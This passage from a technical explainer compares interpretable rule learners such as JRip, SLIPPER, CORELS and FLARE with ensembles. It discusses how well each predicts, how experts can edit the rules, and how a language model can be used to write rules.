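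Some faulty edits can be caught without any data. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks investors questions and recommends a portfolio. The system starts with rules that ILASP, a logic-based learner, learned from a survey of investors. One rule might be that people aged 55 or over plan for a shorter period than average, with a confidence of 0.8 because 80% of them do.

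Before any rule affects a recommendation, a developer reads it as an English sentence and accepts, edits or drops it. The system rejects an edit that mentions an unknown preference, gives no direction, or sets a threshold, confidence or strength outside 0 to 1. It explains each rejection and records the developer's decision on each rule. It can also work out what the approved rules imply together, which can reveal conflicts that someone reading the rules one at a time would not see.

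These checks would have caught some mistakes that are easy to make in a text editor, such as misspelling an attribute, but they don't test whether a rule is true. A developer could reverse the rule about older investors, and the system would accept it as long as the numbers were in range.

As a later safeguard, the system can weaken some false rules. During a conversation, an investor may state a hard rule, such as never exceeding a certain level of risk, and the system then excludes every portfolio that breaks it. If the investor's own choices keep violating the rule, the system makes it a soft rule, which counts against a portfolio without excluding it. Tiwari and colleagues tested the recommendations with simulated investors but did not test the developer's review with people.

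### When the expert and the data disagree

The systems give very different answers to the officer whose correction contradicts the records:

| System | Which one prevails | What people can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baum and colleagues | The expert | The new scores of every rule set on the front |
| GuideR | The expert, with rare exceptions | The cost, if someone also trains without the instruction |
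| Daly and colleagues, soft | The model's answer for the altered case | Both answers and the alteration |
| Daly and colleagues, hard | The expert | Both answers and the alteration |
| FROTE | Whichever has more weight in the training data | How far the new model agrees with the rule |
| CoExplain | The user decides how much to accept | Both trees, their accuracy and the changes |
| RuleChef | The held-out data | Each rule's held-out precision |
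| GUIDE | The developer at first, then the investor's choices | Each rule in English and what the developer did with it |

Neither the expert's corrections nor the held-out data should always prevail. A system that accepted every correction would keep the officer's, but it would also keep the hazard ratings that made the mining model miss most of the dangerous shifts. Among the students who sorted e-mail, about one correction in five introduced an error. Always following the held-out data would filter out many such mistakes, but it would also restore the asthma pattern in a pneumonia model every time a doctor removed it.

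Whether to trust the expert or the data depends on why they differ. If the expert knows something about how people made the records, such as the practice at the northern branch, the expert's rule should stand until someone has checked the files. If the expert is only guessing at a threshold, as the students did, the data are the better guide. None of these systems prompts the expert for the reason, but a designer can record it in a comment beside the rule, with the number of held-out cases whose predictions the correction changed.

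With JRip, it is simplest to keep the expert's rules in a separate block above the learned ones, much like the exceptions in ripple-down rules, and to put them back after each training run. Some corrections will eventually become unnecessary. Daly and colleagues suggest that once the training data reflect a new policy, its rule could move from the added layer into the learner as a constraint. The bank could test whether it still needs the officer's rule by training JRip without it. If the branch's records are now accurate and the new model already treats northern loans like any others, the bank can delete the rule.

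## How much accuracy a short rule set gives up

JRip usually predicts much better than guessing but worse than a black-box ensemble trained on the same table. In the largest comparison that includes JRip, it was about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ensemble. The gap between simple models and ensembles varies widely from one table to the next.

### JRip among 179 classifiers

Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, ran 179 classification programs on 121 data sets, nearly all of them from the UCI repository. These are some of the average results:

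| Method | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict the most common class | 49.2% | 508 | 2.7 |
| Rules on a single attribute (OneR) | 63.3% | 367 | 33.3 |
| JRip, default settings | 74.8% | 252 | 51.4 |
| JRip, tuned | 75.6% | 244 | 50.9 |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 235 | 53.7 |
| Top-ranked random forest | 82.0% | 180 | 63.5 |

Cohen's kappa measures accuracy after correcting for chance, so 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. With its default settings, JRip made 72 more errors per 1,000 cases than the random forest, or 40% more. Tuning the number of optimisation passes between one and five prevented only eight errors and slightly lowered kappa.

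Some of the examples used to test each tuned program had also helped to choose its settings. For each data set, the researchers chose the settings on one random half-and-half split, then split all the examples again into four parts and tested on each part a model trained on the other three. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues say this overlap can't bias the results, but it could make tuned programs look slightly better than they are. The overlap doesn't explain JRip's deficit, though, because a random forest without any tuning scored 81.9%.

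The data preparation may have hurt JRip more. It replaced categories with numbers, so JRip could no longer test "outlook is rainy" directly. If "rainy" was the second of three categories, a rule needed two conditions to pick it out, "at least 2" and "at most 2". In three of the data sets, the task is also to identify one of 100 plant species, with only 16 examples of each. JRip would have had about 12 training examples per species, 8 for growing rules and 4 for pruning them. The average gives each of these data sets as much weight as a two-class medical problem, so the number of extra errors on any particular data set may differ from 72.

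### Why a single list falls behind

One reason is that each JRip condition sets a hard threshold on a single attribute. The top rule of the diabetes model treats a glucose reading of 131 like one of 80, and a reading of 132 like one of 200. Such rules fit especially badly when the outcome depends on a total. Suppose a designer rescales glucose and body mass index to run from 0 to 1, patients fall evenly across all combinations, and a patient has diabetes exactly when the two numbers add up to more than 1. On a graph, the boundary between the classes is a diagonal line, but rules such as "glucose is at least 0.2 and body mass index is at least 0.6" can only build a staircase. With k rules of this form, the lowest possible error is

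1 / (4k + 2)

because the staircase and the diagonal enclose 2k + 1 small triangles with sides of 1/(2k + 1), and their total area is the error. One rule gets 167 patients in 1,000 wrong, four rules get 56 wrong, and twelve still get 20 wrong. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, could get them all right. In an ensemble, hundreds of trees cut at slightly different values, and their votes smooth out the staircase.

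Greedy search is a more doubtful explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin warns that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary greedy decision trees with trees from GOSDT, a program that searches for a provably optimal balance of error and size. Across 79 two-class data sets, the optimal trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate, and took about 100 times as long to learn. If rule lists behave the same way, a better search would make JRip's lists shorter but not much more accurate.

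Rules that cover few examples are also unreliable. A rule that is right 60% of the time has a 0.6⁵, or about 8%, chance of getting five out of five training examples right. If JRip tries 100 such rules, about eight will look perfect. Pruning removes many of them, but two or three pruning examples are too few to catch them all, so a list with many narrow rules will contain some that looked good only by luck.

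An ensemble can reduce the effect of such accidents by averaging over many models. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues tested several Weka programs alone and in combination. In bagging, each version of a model learns from a different random sample of the examples, and the versions vote. In boosting, each new version concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

| Model | Alone | Bagged | Boosted |
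| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule list (PART) | 75.8% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Decision tree (J48) | 76.2% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| Tree with randomly limited choices of attribute | 73.9% | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| Rules on a single attribute (OneR) | 63.3% | 64.2% | 64.2% |

They didn't combine JRip models in this way, but they did bag PART, a similar learner that takes each rule from the best branch of a partly built tree. Bagged PART made 24 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than PART alone. The randomised trees gained more, and Weka's random forest, which combines 500 of them, reached 80.0% accuracy. The single-attribute rules hardly improved, because all the versions share the same limitation and voting can't remove an error that they all make. Combining models also makes the result harder to read, because finding out why ten PART lists predicted a class means tracing the case through all ten.

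### Newer rule learners

More than a decade after those results, *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared thirteen interpretable methods with random forests and gradient boosting on 30 UCI data sets. The thirteen did not include RIPPER. The closest method was FURIA, which builds on RIPPER but gives its rules soft boundaries and no fixed order.

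| Method | Average number of rules or leaves | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SamRuLe | 15 | 70.5% | 295 |
| FERL, compact | 6 | 77.8% | 222 |
| FURIA | 69 | 78.5% | 215 |
| NeuRules | 19 | 79.3% | 207 |
| CART (a single decision tree) | 175 | 79.8% | 202 |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 28 | 80.6% | 194 |
| Logistic regression | – | 81.1% | 189 |
| FERL, deep | 143 | 83.2% | 168 |
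| Gradient boosting | – | 85.6% | 144 |
| Random forest | – | 86.6% | 134 |

The three rule learners with fewer than 20 rules made between 73 and 161 more errors per 1,000 cases than the random forest. The smallest difference is close to JRip's in 2014, although the data sets and programs are different. SamRuLe uses a sample of the data to look for a nearly optimal rule list, and its poor result is another sign that better search alone does not eliminate the difference in accuracy.

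FERL is the researchers' own method, so they had more reason to get good results from it than from its rivals. It repeatedly resamples the data and finds the best cut each time, then centres the threshold on the median cut and sets its width from the spread of the cuts. Across that width, a condition changes gradually from true to false. This reduces the problem of hard thresholds, and the deep version falls short of the random forest by half as much as NeuRules does. But that version has 143 rules and combines evidence from several of them for each case, so people can't read it as they would a short JRip list.

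Newer methods have reduced the size of rule models more than they have improved their accuracy. NeuRules, for example, performs nearly as well as CART with only 19 rules, compared with CART's 175 leaves.

### How much the gap varies

A simple model can do almost as well as an ensemble on some tables even if it trails on average. *XNNTab* (2025), a paper about an interpretable neural network, compares single decision trees with XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, on seven data sets. Measured by F1 averaged over the classes, XGBoost's lead was 1.5 points on one data set, 19 on another, and between 3 and 10 on the rest. The single tree beat a random forest on two of the seven. These results are for trees, not rule lists, but they show why a designer has to measure the gap on their own data.

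Random forests and boosted trees are also no longer the strongest competitors. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. It takes labelled examples and new cases, and predicts the classes of the new cases without the usual training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the makers of one such model, the top ten methods on the 51 data sets of the TabArena benchmark are all either tabular foundation models or AutoML systems, which choose and combine models automatically. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, an independent test on 19 data sets updated in October 2026, also rates the foundation models above boosted trees.

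These rankings show which model scored higher, but not by how much. The margins can be small, and they don't always favour the newer models. On eight medical data sets in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on four and lower on four, and the largest difference was 3.3 points. Boosted trees may still be the better choice for some tables. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* repeats a rule of thumb that favours them for two-class tables of more than 44,000 rows, and for smaller ones with many categorical attributes.

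None of these comparisons includes a rule learner, so the accuracy gap between JRip and the best current models is unknown. It is probably at least as large as the gap between JRip and a random forest, except on datasets where every method does about equally well.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin argues that designers often accept a black box without checking whether they need one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her claim concerns tables whose attributes have a natural meaning, where the designer can prepare the data well and improve it after looking at the results. Under those conditions, she writes, boosted trees, random forests and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or decision lists.

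Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County in Florida, this rule list was about as accurate:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
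3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

As in a two-class JRip model, the order of the rules before the default doesn't matter. The program that learned the list, CORELS, minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

and proves that no other list it could have built does better. With λ at 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

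The example shows that a complicated and expensive model may be no better than three rules. It is weaker evidence about ensembles, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods are about as accurate as interpretable ones at predicting new arrests. But whether someone will be arrested depends on many things that no table records, so no model may be able to predict it very well.

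The benchmarks contradict the claim that a short rule list will usually match an ensemble, but Rudin's claim is weaker than that. They test hers less directly, because Fernández-Delgado and colleagues deliberately did little to prepare the data, and some of their tables, such as the sonar echoes, have attributes that mean nothing to most people. Her conditions also make the claim hard to refute, since one can always attribute a remaining gap to poor data preparation.

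Rudin also asks whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by CART, a method from 1984. Newer tests by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez partly answer this question. Most of the modern rule learners they tested did not beat CART, and all of them did worse than the ensembles.

### The interpretable models that do keep up

Better support for Rudin comes from additive models, which learn a curve for each attribute and add up the values. Caruana and colleagues used one to graph pneumonia risks. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common methods on 20 data sets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. The common methods included random forests and two programs for boosted trees, but no rule lists.

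Larger studies have since reached similar conclusions. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model that also includes pairs of attributes. On a benchmark of 300 tables, it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods and performed comparably to XGBoost. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers and finds no consistent winner between the two, although neural networks tended to do better on larger tables. Among the interpretable classifiers that Billa and colleagues tested, an additive model did slightly better than the rest, and most of the others were hard to tell apart.

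These models are less readable than a short rule list, because tracing one decision requires looking up a value on every curve and adding the values. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, also objects that the most accurate additive models often learn shapes too irregular for practitioners to compare with what they know about the subject, especially for pairs of attributes. Koike therefore allows only simple shapes. On six data sets, the simpler model was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs.

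So "interpretable models can match ensembles" is often true of additive models, but it doesn't follow that a list of four JRip rules can.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr offer a mathematical reason to expect that simple and accurate models exist. In a large family of complicated models, the Rashomon set is all the models whose error is close to the lowest that any of them achieves, say within one percentage point. If this set is large, and the family also contains a simple model close to every complicated one, the set probably contains a simple model too.

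The first premise, that different models can fit the same data about equally well, is plausible. Murphy and Pazzani's 25,000 decision trees that all fitted the same 20 examples are an extreme case. In the 2014 comparison, the top random forest was not significantly more accurate than a support vector machine, which works in a completely different way.

The second premise often fails for short rule lists. In the example with the diagonal boundary, countless weighted sums have an error below 1%, but a rule list of the kind described needs at least 25 rules to match that. A large set of good models can therefore contain many simple formulas but no short rule list. The benchmarks suggest that this is common, because an average gap of 7 points is far too large to count as "nearly as accurate".

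Noisy labels make near-ties more likely. Suppose a share ρ of the labels in a two-class table are wrong at random. A model's measured accuracy is then

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy

so any difference between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If an ensemble is really right 90% of the time and a rule list 82%, flipping 20% of the labels gives them measured accuracies of 74.0% and 69.2%. The gap has fallen from 8 points to 4.8, and more models will lie within a given distance of the best one. Noise also makes complicated models more likely to fit accidents in the training data, which gives designers another reason to choose simple ones.

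The meaning of such a near-tie depends on the source of the noise. If the outcome is partly a matter of chance, as with a future arrest, the simple model is almost as good as anything available. But if clerks have mistyped the diagnoses, the ensemble still classifies 80 more patients in every 1,000 correctly, and the faulty labels make its advantage look smaller.

### What average accuracy leaves out

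Accuracy counts all errors equally, so a less accurate rule list may still suit a hospital better if it misses fewer illnesses. Similarly, the bank could gain from an edit that lowered accuracy but avoided bad loans. But a fair comparison would first adjust both models for how much harm each kind of error does, and ensembles are usually easier to adjust. An ensemble can give nearly every patient a different probability, so the designer can lower the cutoff for "ill" in small steps. The sonar model can give only three probabilities, one for each line of the printout.

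Coarse probabilities also make it harder to pick out the doubtful cases that a person should check. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ranked each model's predictions from most to least confident and averaged the error rate as they included more of them. The averages were 6.3% for the random forest, 14.1% for NeuRules and 19.9% for CART. CART's average is barely below its error rate on all cases (20.2%), so its confidence was almost no help in finding those cases. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor could therefore lose more by choosing a single tree than the difference in accuracy suggests.

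Benchmarks usually draw training and test examples at random from the same table, but new cases may come from a different population. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a connected region out of each of 40 tables, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. Their additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, another program for boosted trees. The models predicted numbers rather than classes, and the study included no rule lists. Billa and colleagues changed the proportions of the two classes by up to a factor of two and still found no clear ranking among interpretable classifiers. Neither study tested whether short rule lists cope with such changes better than ensembles do.

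Data entry mistakes can reduce a complicated model's accuracy. Rudin points out that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 entries, the chance of at least one error is about 73%, compared with 3% for a form that asks only for age, sex and prior offences. Not every error changes the prediction, but a benchmark on clean data doesn't measure the effect of those that do.

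Comparing methods on a fixed dataset also leaves out the benefit of finding faults by reading the model, such as the asthma rule. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again produced larger gains. The team's most accurate models were simple and used meaningful attributes.

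Such gains are not guaranteed. When Digitale and colleagues removed the rules that clinicians disputed most, their ventilator model barely improved. Corrections to the data can also benefit an ensemble, so a designer could use JRip to find faults in a table and then train a random forest on the corrected version. To measure how much accuracy the readable model gives up, the designer should train both models on the corrected table and compare them on the same held-out cases. Rudin similarly proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box for important decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

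## Rule learners that come closer to ensembles

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap between rule lists and ensembles by searching harder for the best list, letting several rules vote on each case, extracting rules from trained models and, most recently, having a language model write the rules. Voting has brought the largest gains on ordinary tabular data, but it makes the effect of an edit harder to predict.

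Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, tested many such learners on 42 tables from a collection called OpenML-CC18. They scored them by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of that class's cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. If 10 of 100 patients are ill and a model classifies everyone as healthy, its accuracy is 90%. But its F1 is 95 for the healthy and 0 for the ill, so its macro-F1 is 47.

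| Method | Kind of model | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORELS | Rule list from an exact search | 65.9 |
| RIPPER | Rule list | 66.6 |
| CLASSY | Rule list chosen by description length | 68.6 |
| RRL | Weighted rules | 70.0 |
| CART | Single decision tree | 73.5 |
| FLARE, small version | Weighted rules | 74.0 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules taken from trees | 74.4 |
| FLARE, accurate version | Weighted rules, averaged over eight models | 77.7 |
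| Random forest | Black-box ensemble | 77.8 |
| CatBoost | Black-box ensemble (boosted trees) | 78.8 |

This test used a Python version of RIPPER that trains a separate model for each class when there are more than two, so JRip might score somewhat differently. CORELS finished on only 34 of the 42 tables.

### Searching harder for the list

CORELS, which learned the three-rule list for predicting arrests, builds rules from a fixed set of conditions, so someone first has to divide each numeric attribute into a few ranges, such as four age groups. CORELS then searches for the rule list with the lowest total of training error plus a penalty for each rule.

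There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS rules out whole families of them. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule and the best list so far has three rules and gets 20% of the examples wrong, for a score of 0.23. CORELS then considers lists that begin with two particular rules, which together get 21.5% of all examples wrong. Later rules can't undo those mistakes, because the first rule that covers an example decides its prediction. Every list with this beginning therefore scores at least 0.215 + 0.02 = 0.235, so CORELS can discard them all. If it checks or rules out every possible list, the best one it has found is provably optimal.

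"Optimal" here means the best score on the training data using a given set of conditions. A threshold outside that set can't appear in the list, however useful it would be. Proença and van Leeuwen, in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, describe such methods as giving "an exact solution to an approximate problem". The search may also end early. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez stopped it after 100,000 steps, so some of their lists may have been only the best found by then.

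Proença and van Leeuwen's own learner, CLASSY, searches greedily but uses description length to choose every rule, whereas RIPPER uses it only to decide when to stop and which rules to keep. CLASSY starts by collecting every combination of up to four conditions that occurs often enough in the data. It then adds the rule that saves the most bits per example covered, sets those examples aside and repeats until no rule reduces the total description length. Counting the saving per example favours narrow, accurate rules over broad, mediocre ones.

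On a table of 101 animals in seven classes, CLASSY learned this list:

| Rule | Animals covered |
| --- | --- |
| No backbone | 10 invertebrates, 8 bugs |
| Otherwise, does not breathe air | 13 fish, 1 reptile |
| Otherwise, has feathers | 20 birds |
| Otherwise, gives no milk | 4 reptiles, 4 amphibians |
| Default | 41 mammals |

Without any rules, sending the classes of all the animals would take about 255 bits. CLASSY's code starts by treating the seven classes as equally likely, so the first label under each rule takes log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. It then adjusts to the labels it has already sent. By the twentieth bird under the rule about feathers, a label takes only 0.4 bits. With the four rules, the labels take 110 bits and the rules 31, for a total of 141.

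The list predicts the right class for 88 of the 101 animals. It never predicts a bug, because other invertebrates are slightly more common under the first rule, but that rule gives bugs a probability of nearly one half, so a reader can see that the list is unsure there. The order of the rules matters, as in JRip's lists for three or more classes. "Gives no milk" points to reptiles and amphibians only because earlier rules have already matched the birds and fish.

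The gain from better search is small. CLASSY beat RIPPER by 2 points on the 42 tables, and CORELS scored slightly lower than RIPPER. This agrees with the earlier comparison of decision trees, where optimal search made the trees smaller but not more accurate.

Better search doesn't make the model harder to read, because the result is still a short list. Fixing the possible conditions before the search can even help an expert. A doctor can choose clinically meaningful cut points, such as a body mass index of 30, and remove any condition that makes no medical sense. If CORELS completes its search both with and without a condition, the rise in its score is exactly how much worse the best list becomes on the training data when that condition is removed.

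### Letting several rules vote

In 1999, Cohen and Singer, in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner*, presented SLIPPER. It grows and prunes each rule much as RIPPER does, but it keeps the covered examples and changes how much they count. With n training examples in two classes, it works like this:

1. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n.
2. Let p and q be the total weights of the positives and negatives that a rule covers. SLIPPER adds the condition that gives the largest value of √p − √q.
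3. The finished rule gets a confidence of α = ½ ln((p + ε)/(q + ε)), where ε = 1/(2n) keeps α finite if the rule covers no negatives.
4. SLIPPER multiplies the weight of each covered positive by e^(−α) and of each covered negative by e^α. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

In any round, SLIPPER may choose the default rule instead of a new one. The default covers every case and is the only rule that votes for the negative class. To classify a case, SLIPPER adds the confidences of all the rules that cover it and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero.

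In the invented table of 300 positives and 1,200 negatives, SLIPPER would choose the default first, with a confidence of −0.69. Reweighting then gives the two classes the same total weight. The rule "A and C", which covers 94 positives and 7 negatives, now has p = 0.157 and q = 0.003, so its confidence is 1.94. A case covered only by this rule and the default scores 1.94 − 0.69 = 1.25, so the model predicts the positive class.

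The 94 covered positives keep about a seventh of their weight, while the weight of the 7 covered negatives rises about sevenfold. These new weights strongly favor a next rule that avoids those negatives. JRip would have deleted both groups, so its later rules couldn't correct the mistake.

On 32 two-class problems, SLIPPER had a lower error than RIPPER on 20, a higher one on 9 and the same on 3, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Its errors were about 4% lower on average. It did worse on the sonar table, with an error of 25.5% against 24.2% for RIPPER. SLIPPER used an average of 17.8 rules, compared with 6.0 for RIPPER.

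### Deleting a rule that votes

The weights make a model harder to edit by hand. Suppose a bank's model has a default of −1.0 and three rules that vote for "bad loan", with weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. A loan officer deletes the first rule.

| Rules that cover the loan | Score before | Prediction before | Score after | Prediction after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.6 | Bad | −0.3 | Good |
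| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | Bad | −0.6 | Good |
| 1 only | −0.1 | Good | −1.0 | Good |
| 2 and 3 | −0.3 | Good | −0.3 | Good |

The prediction for the loan in the top row changes from bad to good, although rules 2 and 3 still cover the loan and both vote for "bad". In a two-class JRip list, either of those rules would be enough to keep the prediction. Here, not even rule 1 is a sufficient reason to call a loan bad, as the third row shows.

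The officer could have the program fit new weights to the remaining rules after the deletion. That might restore some of the lost predictions, but it would also change the scores of loans that rule 1 never covered.

### FLARE's labels and points

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's FLARE, from November 2026, replaces hard thresholds with overlapping labels. A person aged 27 is "young" to a degree of 0.92 and a "young adult" to a degree of 0.08. A rule holds to the degree given by multiplying the degrees of its conditions. Each class then gets a score:

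score = starting value + sum of (points × degree to which the rule holds)

FLARE predicts the class with the highest score. When there are only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign decides.

One small FLARE model predicts whether someone in a census table earns at most $50,000. For an unmarried woman of 27 with a master's degree, the score starts at −1.13. Living outside a family adds 1.79, being young adds 1.13 × 0.92 = 1.04, and her postgraduate education subtracts 0.73. The other rules bring the total to 2.85, so the model predicts that she earns at most $50,000.

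Several of this model's 35 rules are open to question. Very high capital gains count 3.94 points towards a high income, as expected, but "high" gains count 3.42 points towards a low one. The model also gives 0.57 points towards a low income for being Black and 0.33 for being a woman. An expert can see all this in minutes, which would be impossible with a random forest, but working out what would happen without those rules takes longer.

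With more than two classes, each rule gives points to every class, so a reader has to read a row of numbers for each rule. This is hard to avoid, because letting each rule give points to only one class lowered macro-F1 by 5 to 28 points on the three multi-class tables tested.

### The importance of the weights

FLARE scored 7.69 to 12.38 macro-F1 points higher than the seven rule learners it was compared with. The averages in the results table differ by slightly less, presumably because CORELS and another learner did not finish every dataset. FLARE beat RIPPER on all 42 datasets and did about as well as random forests. Tuned boosted trees scored 1.00 to 1.11 points higher than FLARE.

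Much of this gain comes from how FLARE weights its rules rather than from which rules it finds. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave one FLARE model 100 random rules, each with a single condition, and let it learn only the weights. It scored 71.3, while RRL, the best published differentiable rule learner they tested, scored 70.0 after tuning. Differentiable rule learners learn rules by small, gradual adjustments, as a neural network learns.

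The result does not mean that any random rules will do. The researchers also took four published learners, kept the rules that each had found and fitted new weights. Then they replaced those rules with the same number of random ones of similar length. These are the macro-F1 scores with default settings:

| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
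| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 |

New weights improved all four averages, though DR-Net's gain was not statistically significant. The random rules did worse than each learner's original model. Random rules seem to work well only when there are enough of the right kind to form a useful combination once weighted. Searching for better conditions also raised the score of the 100-rule FLARE model from 71.3 to 73.6.

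Search matters more to someone who wants to learn from the rules. On four artificial problems with a known true rule for each class, FLARE classified every test case correctly with or without search. But the finished model contained 90% of the true rules in exact form with search, and only 42% without it. Well-chosen weights can give the right answers from rules that don't describe the real pattern, and accuracy on held-out data would not reveal this.

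### A large FLARE and a small one

The results that rival random forests come from the accurate version of FLARE, which averages eight models of up to 120 rules each. With its default settings, about 269 different rules remain, which is too many to read as a whole the way people read a JRip printout.

The small version is a single model limited to 40 rules. On average it keeps 33, with 1.4 conditions each, and scores 74.0, which is 7 points above RIPPER but nearly 5 below boosted trees. A designer therefore has to choose between the large version's accuracy and the small version's shorter rule list.

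A few rules can explain a single decision of the large version almost completely, so tracing one is more practical than the total number of rules suggests. When FLARE added up only the ten largest contributions to each decision, it lost about 1 point on average, and only 0.3 on two-class tables. With only the five strongest rules, it lost about 3 points.

On TabArena, a collection with 38 classification tasks, FLARE trailed boosted trees by more than it did on the first collection. Its AUC on the two-class tables was 0.825, compared with 0.841 to 0.850 for the trees. An additive model matched FLARE on the first collection and beat it on 37 of the 38 TabArena tasks, so designers who are willing to read sums of points may prefer an additive model. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not test whether people understand FLARE's rules or whether training with other random seeds produces the same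 rules.

### Taking rules from a trained model

Every tree in an ensemble contains rules, one for each path from the top to a leaf. RuleFit trains many small trees, turns their paths into rules and fits a weight to each rule and each original attribute. On the 42 tables it scored 74.4 with an average of 378 rules, while the small version of FLARE scored about the same with 33. The rules in the ventilator model that Digitale and colleagues reviewed in 2025 also came from boosted trees.

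RuleFit and the ventilator model learn their weights from the real outcomes and make their own predictions, so editing the rules changes what the model does. Rules can also imitate another model. A designer runs the trained model on many cases and trains a rule learner on its predictions instead of the real labels. Nobody has to label the cases, so the designer can use as many as are available. The 2018 paper *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* used JRip to imitate a trained model.

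The usual measure of an imitation is fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the original model give the same answer. Suppose a neural network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 patients as ill or healthy, and a set of rules agrees with it on 920, for a fidelity of 92%. On the other 80, exactly one of the two is right, so the rules could be right about as few as 820 patients or as many as 980. We can't tell from fidelity alone whether the rules are more or less accurate than the network.

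Rules with high average fidelity can also be a poor guide to the network for a particular group. If 60 of the 80 disagreements concern the 100 patients with asthma, the rules match the network on only 40% of those patients and on 98% of the others. The rules would then mislead someone looking for a fault like the asthma pattern about the patients it affects. A designer should measure fidelity separately for any group that experts worry about.

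Editing rules that imitate a network doesn't change the network, so it can lower the rules' fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network. If a doctor corrects a threshold and the rules then disagree with the network on 30 more patients, fidelity falls from 92% to 89%. A hospital that wants to replace the network with the corrected rules should first compare them with a JRip model trained on the real outcomes, which might be just as accurate.

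### Having a language model write the rules

CLIPPER, which Kumar and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses a large language model for SLIPPER's rule search. The team includes William Cohen, who wrote RIPPER and co-wrote SLIPPER. In each round, the language model receives the attribute names and up to 100 examples, with heavily weighted examples more likely to be included. It writes one rule as a short Python function. CLIPPER then tests the rule on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and reweights the examples as SLIPPER does.

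In a run on the census table, the language model first considered a rule that classed people as high earners if they were married, had a high level of education and worked at least 40 hours a week. It could query how much weight any condition covered, and found that adding a minimum age of 30 removed a quarter of the covered negatives, by weight, and no positives. It submitted the longer rule, and CLIPPER kept it.

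The finished model doesn't use a language model to make predictions, so it always gives the same answer for the same case, costs almost nothing to run and can work offline. Training is less repeatable than with JRip, because setting the seed doesn't remove the language model's own randomness.

### CLIPPER against SLIPPER and RIPPER

Before building CLIPPER, Kumar and colleagues ran 4,510 experiments with 12 existing learners on eight tables, varying the training size and random seed. SLIPPER was the strongest rule learner, followed by CORELS, so they built on SLIPPER. RuleFit did slightly better than SLIPPER at 250 and 1,200 examples, but the researchers counted it as an ensemble. These experiments are not evidence about CLIPPER itself.

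CLIPPER did best when each prompt also included "hints", which list the best single condition for each attribute according to SLIPPER's search. These are the average error rates on the seven larger tables:

| Training examples | SLIPPER | CLIPPER with hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 23.2% |
| 600 | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| 1,200 | 22.0% | 21.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.3% | 21.6% |

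CLIPPER with hints also had a lower error than RIPPER and CORELS at all five sizes. Its advantage over SLIPPER was largest on small tables and disappeared by 2,000 examples. The comparison includes no random forest or full-sized boosted trees, so it doesn't show how far CLIPPER's error still is from that of a black-box ensemble.

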